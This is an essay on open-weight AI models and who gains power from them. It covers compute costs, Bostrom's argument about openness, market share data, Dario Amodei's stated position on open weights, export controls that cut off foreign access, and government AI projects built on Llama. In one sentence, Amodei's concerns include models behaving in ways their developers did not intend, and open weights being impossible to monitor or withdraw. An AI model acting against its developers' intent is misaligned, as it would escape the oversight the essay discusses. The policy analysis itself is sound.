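Open weights give people much less power if they can't run them. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them in memory would take 20 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people therefore have to rent access.

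Still, running a model takes far less computing than training one. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as processing one, so training DeepSeek's V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens used as much computing as processing about 44 trillion. A government ministry that processed a billion tokens a day would take more than 120 years to use that much. Publishing the weights therefore gives the ministry a model it could never have afforded to train, even if it has to buy or rent some chips to run it.

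Downloading an open model does not let the ministry build the next one. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that he and others opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because they thought anyone with the algorithms could become a leading laboratory. He says people can now use an open model but not improve upon it. That is slightly too strong, since users can retrain a model for their own purposes, but few could produce a better general one because chips are scarce. This scarcity weakens both sides' arguments about open weights, because most people who download a model neither join the race nor gain much control over it.

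Published training methods, by contrast, help the few organisations that already have thousands of chips. Those organisations are the ones in the race, so Bostrom's worry applies more to a detailed paper on efficient training than to the weights of an older model.

Bostrom saw that the effect of openness on power depends on what is scarce. Suppose a small laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of finding each key idea and a large one has a 50 per cent chance. If superintelligence requires three ideas and everyone works in secret, the large laboratory is 125 times as likely to find all three. If the first two are public, it is only five times as likely to find the third. In that case, openness helps small groups a great deal. But if the ideas are public and computing is scarce, influence goes to those who can buy chips, mostly governments and companies that are already rich.

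The market evidence fits this fairly well. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites research in which closed models had 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue, although open ones were about six times cheaper to deploy. Open models have improved since then. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that closed models' share of one marketplace changed with relative prices and capabilities, which suggests that open models compete with them. Customers who can switch have some bargaining power even if they stay, but no say in how the model is made. Scott (2026) objects that an open release gives the public access to a corporate product without ownership or any power to govern it.

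### Amodei's position on open weights

After Anthropic declined to sign the open letter, Dario Amodei set out the company's view in *Our position on open-weights models* on 27 July 2026. He rejected a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to this, because a company might train the most dangerous model in secret for the Chinese army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in ways their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may be riskier for this second risk, since nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But he argues that stopping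 American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Instead of a ban, Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China, crack down on large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He thinks the tests would have to be global and that China might cooperate, at least on biological weapons. In the race example, the first two measures would lengthen America's lead without making its companies more secretive. They would help safety only if the companies spent the extra time on it.

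Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics accused Anthropic of trying to protect its closed models from competition. In August David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, again accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear to win rules that only it can easily follow. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading firms and exempt smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He also said that AI naturally concentrates economic power because it needs so much computing, and that open models only partly solve this because they need it too.

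Amodei's opposition to a ban on cheap Chinese rivals is some evidence that he wasn't only protecting Anthropic's sales, since a ban would have helped them. But limits on chips and distillation would also help Anthropic's business, and testing might hurt open models more than he acknowledges. Alexander called the statement ambiguous because it endorses only open models without dangerous capabilities, and the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Kimi K3.1 Pro had them by December, so a strict test could keep the best open models off the market without a formal ban.

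### Countries without a leading laboratory

Most governments worry mainly about depending on another country. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, and the company's two best models went offline for nearly three weeks. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes how politicians as different as Gabriel Attal and Geert Wilders demanded European independence in AI. Britain began to study how losing access to American models would affect its economy and security.

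In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council calls the order the arrival of a long-feared "kill switch". It notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and that a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services under sanctions. The council warns that data centres in France would not prevent another cut-off if they run American services.

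Open models avoid this danger, and many governments already build on them. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of them language models. Of the 40 that disclose how they were built, 23 started at least partly from someone else's open weights. Meta's Llama accounted for 14 of the 36 base models those 23 used. Saudi Arabia, Greece and Indonesia all have models built on Llama. Building on it spares them most of the expense of training, but one flaw in Llama could affect many countries at once, as Bostrom feared.

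A country that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using that model if companies stop releasing open ones, but it could fall behind neighbours that buy better models. Meta has kept its leading model closed and Alibaba has become more restrictive, though Zuckerberg promised in August to release some open models soon. The French council therefore wants Europe to develop its own advanced models and secure enough computing to train them. Smaller countries could share that expense, or at least avoid depending on a single supplier. Konwinski similarly proposes a shared research institution for scientists, with its own computing, though he concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest companies.

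### Evidence that could change minds

People who fear a race should want to know whether developers use their leads to work on safety. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could record how long each company tests a model before release, and whether that time shrinks when a rival is close. If testing times stay the same, publication does less harm than Bostrom feared. If companies with long leads use them mostly to build stronger models, protecting those leads does little for safety.

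The June suspension of Anthropic's models was a natural experiment in what people can do with open models when they lose access to closed ones. Researchers could compare organisations that had open models ready with those that relied entirely on Anthropic. If the first group carried on with little loss, open weights gave them independence. If both groups mostly waited for Anthropic's models to come back, the benefit was smaller than supporters of openness believe.

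Both sides would also have to reconsider their positions if training became much cheaper. Zuckerberg suggests that AI which improves itself might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If someone published a method like that, many more groups could build leading models. This would spread power much more widely and give a careful developer many more rivals to stay ahead of.
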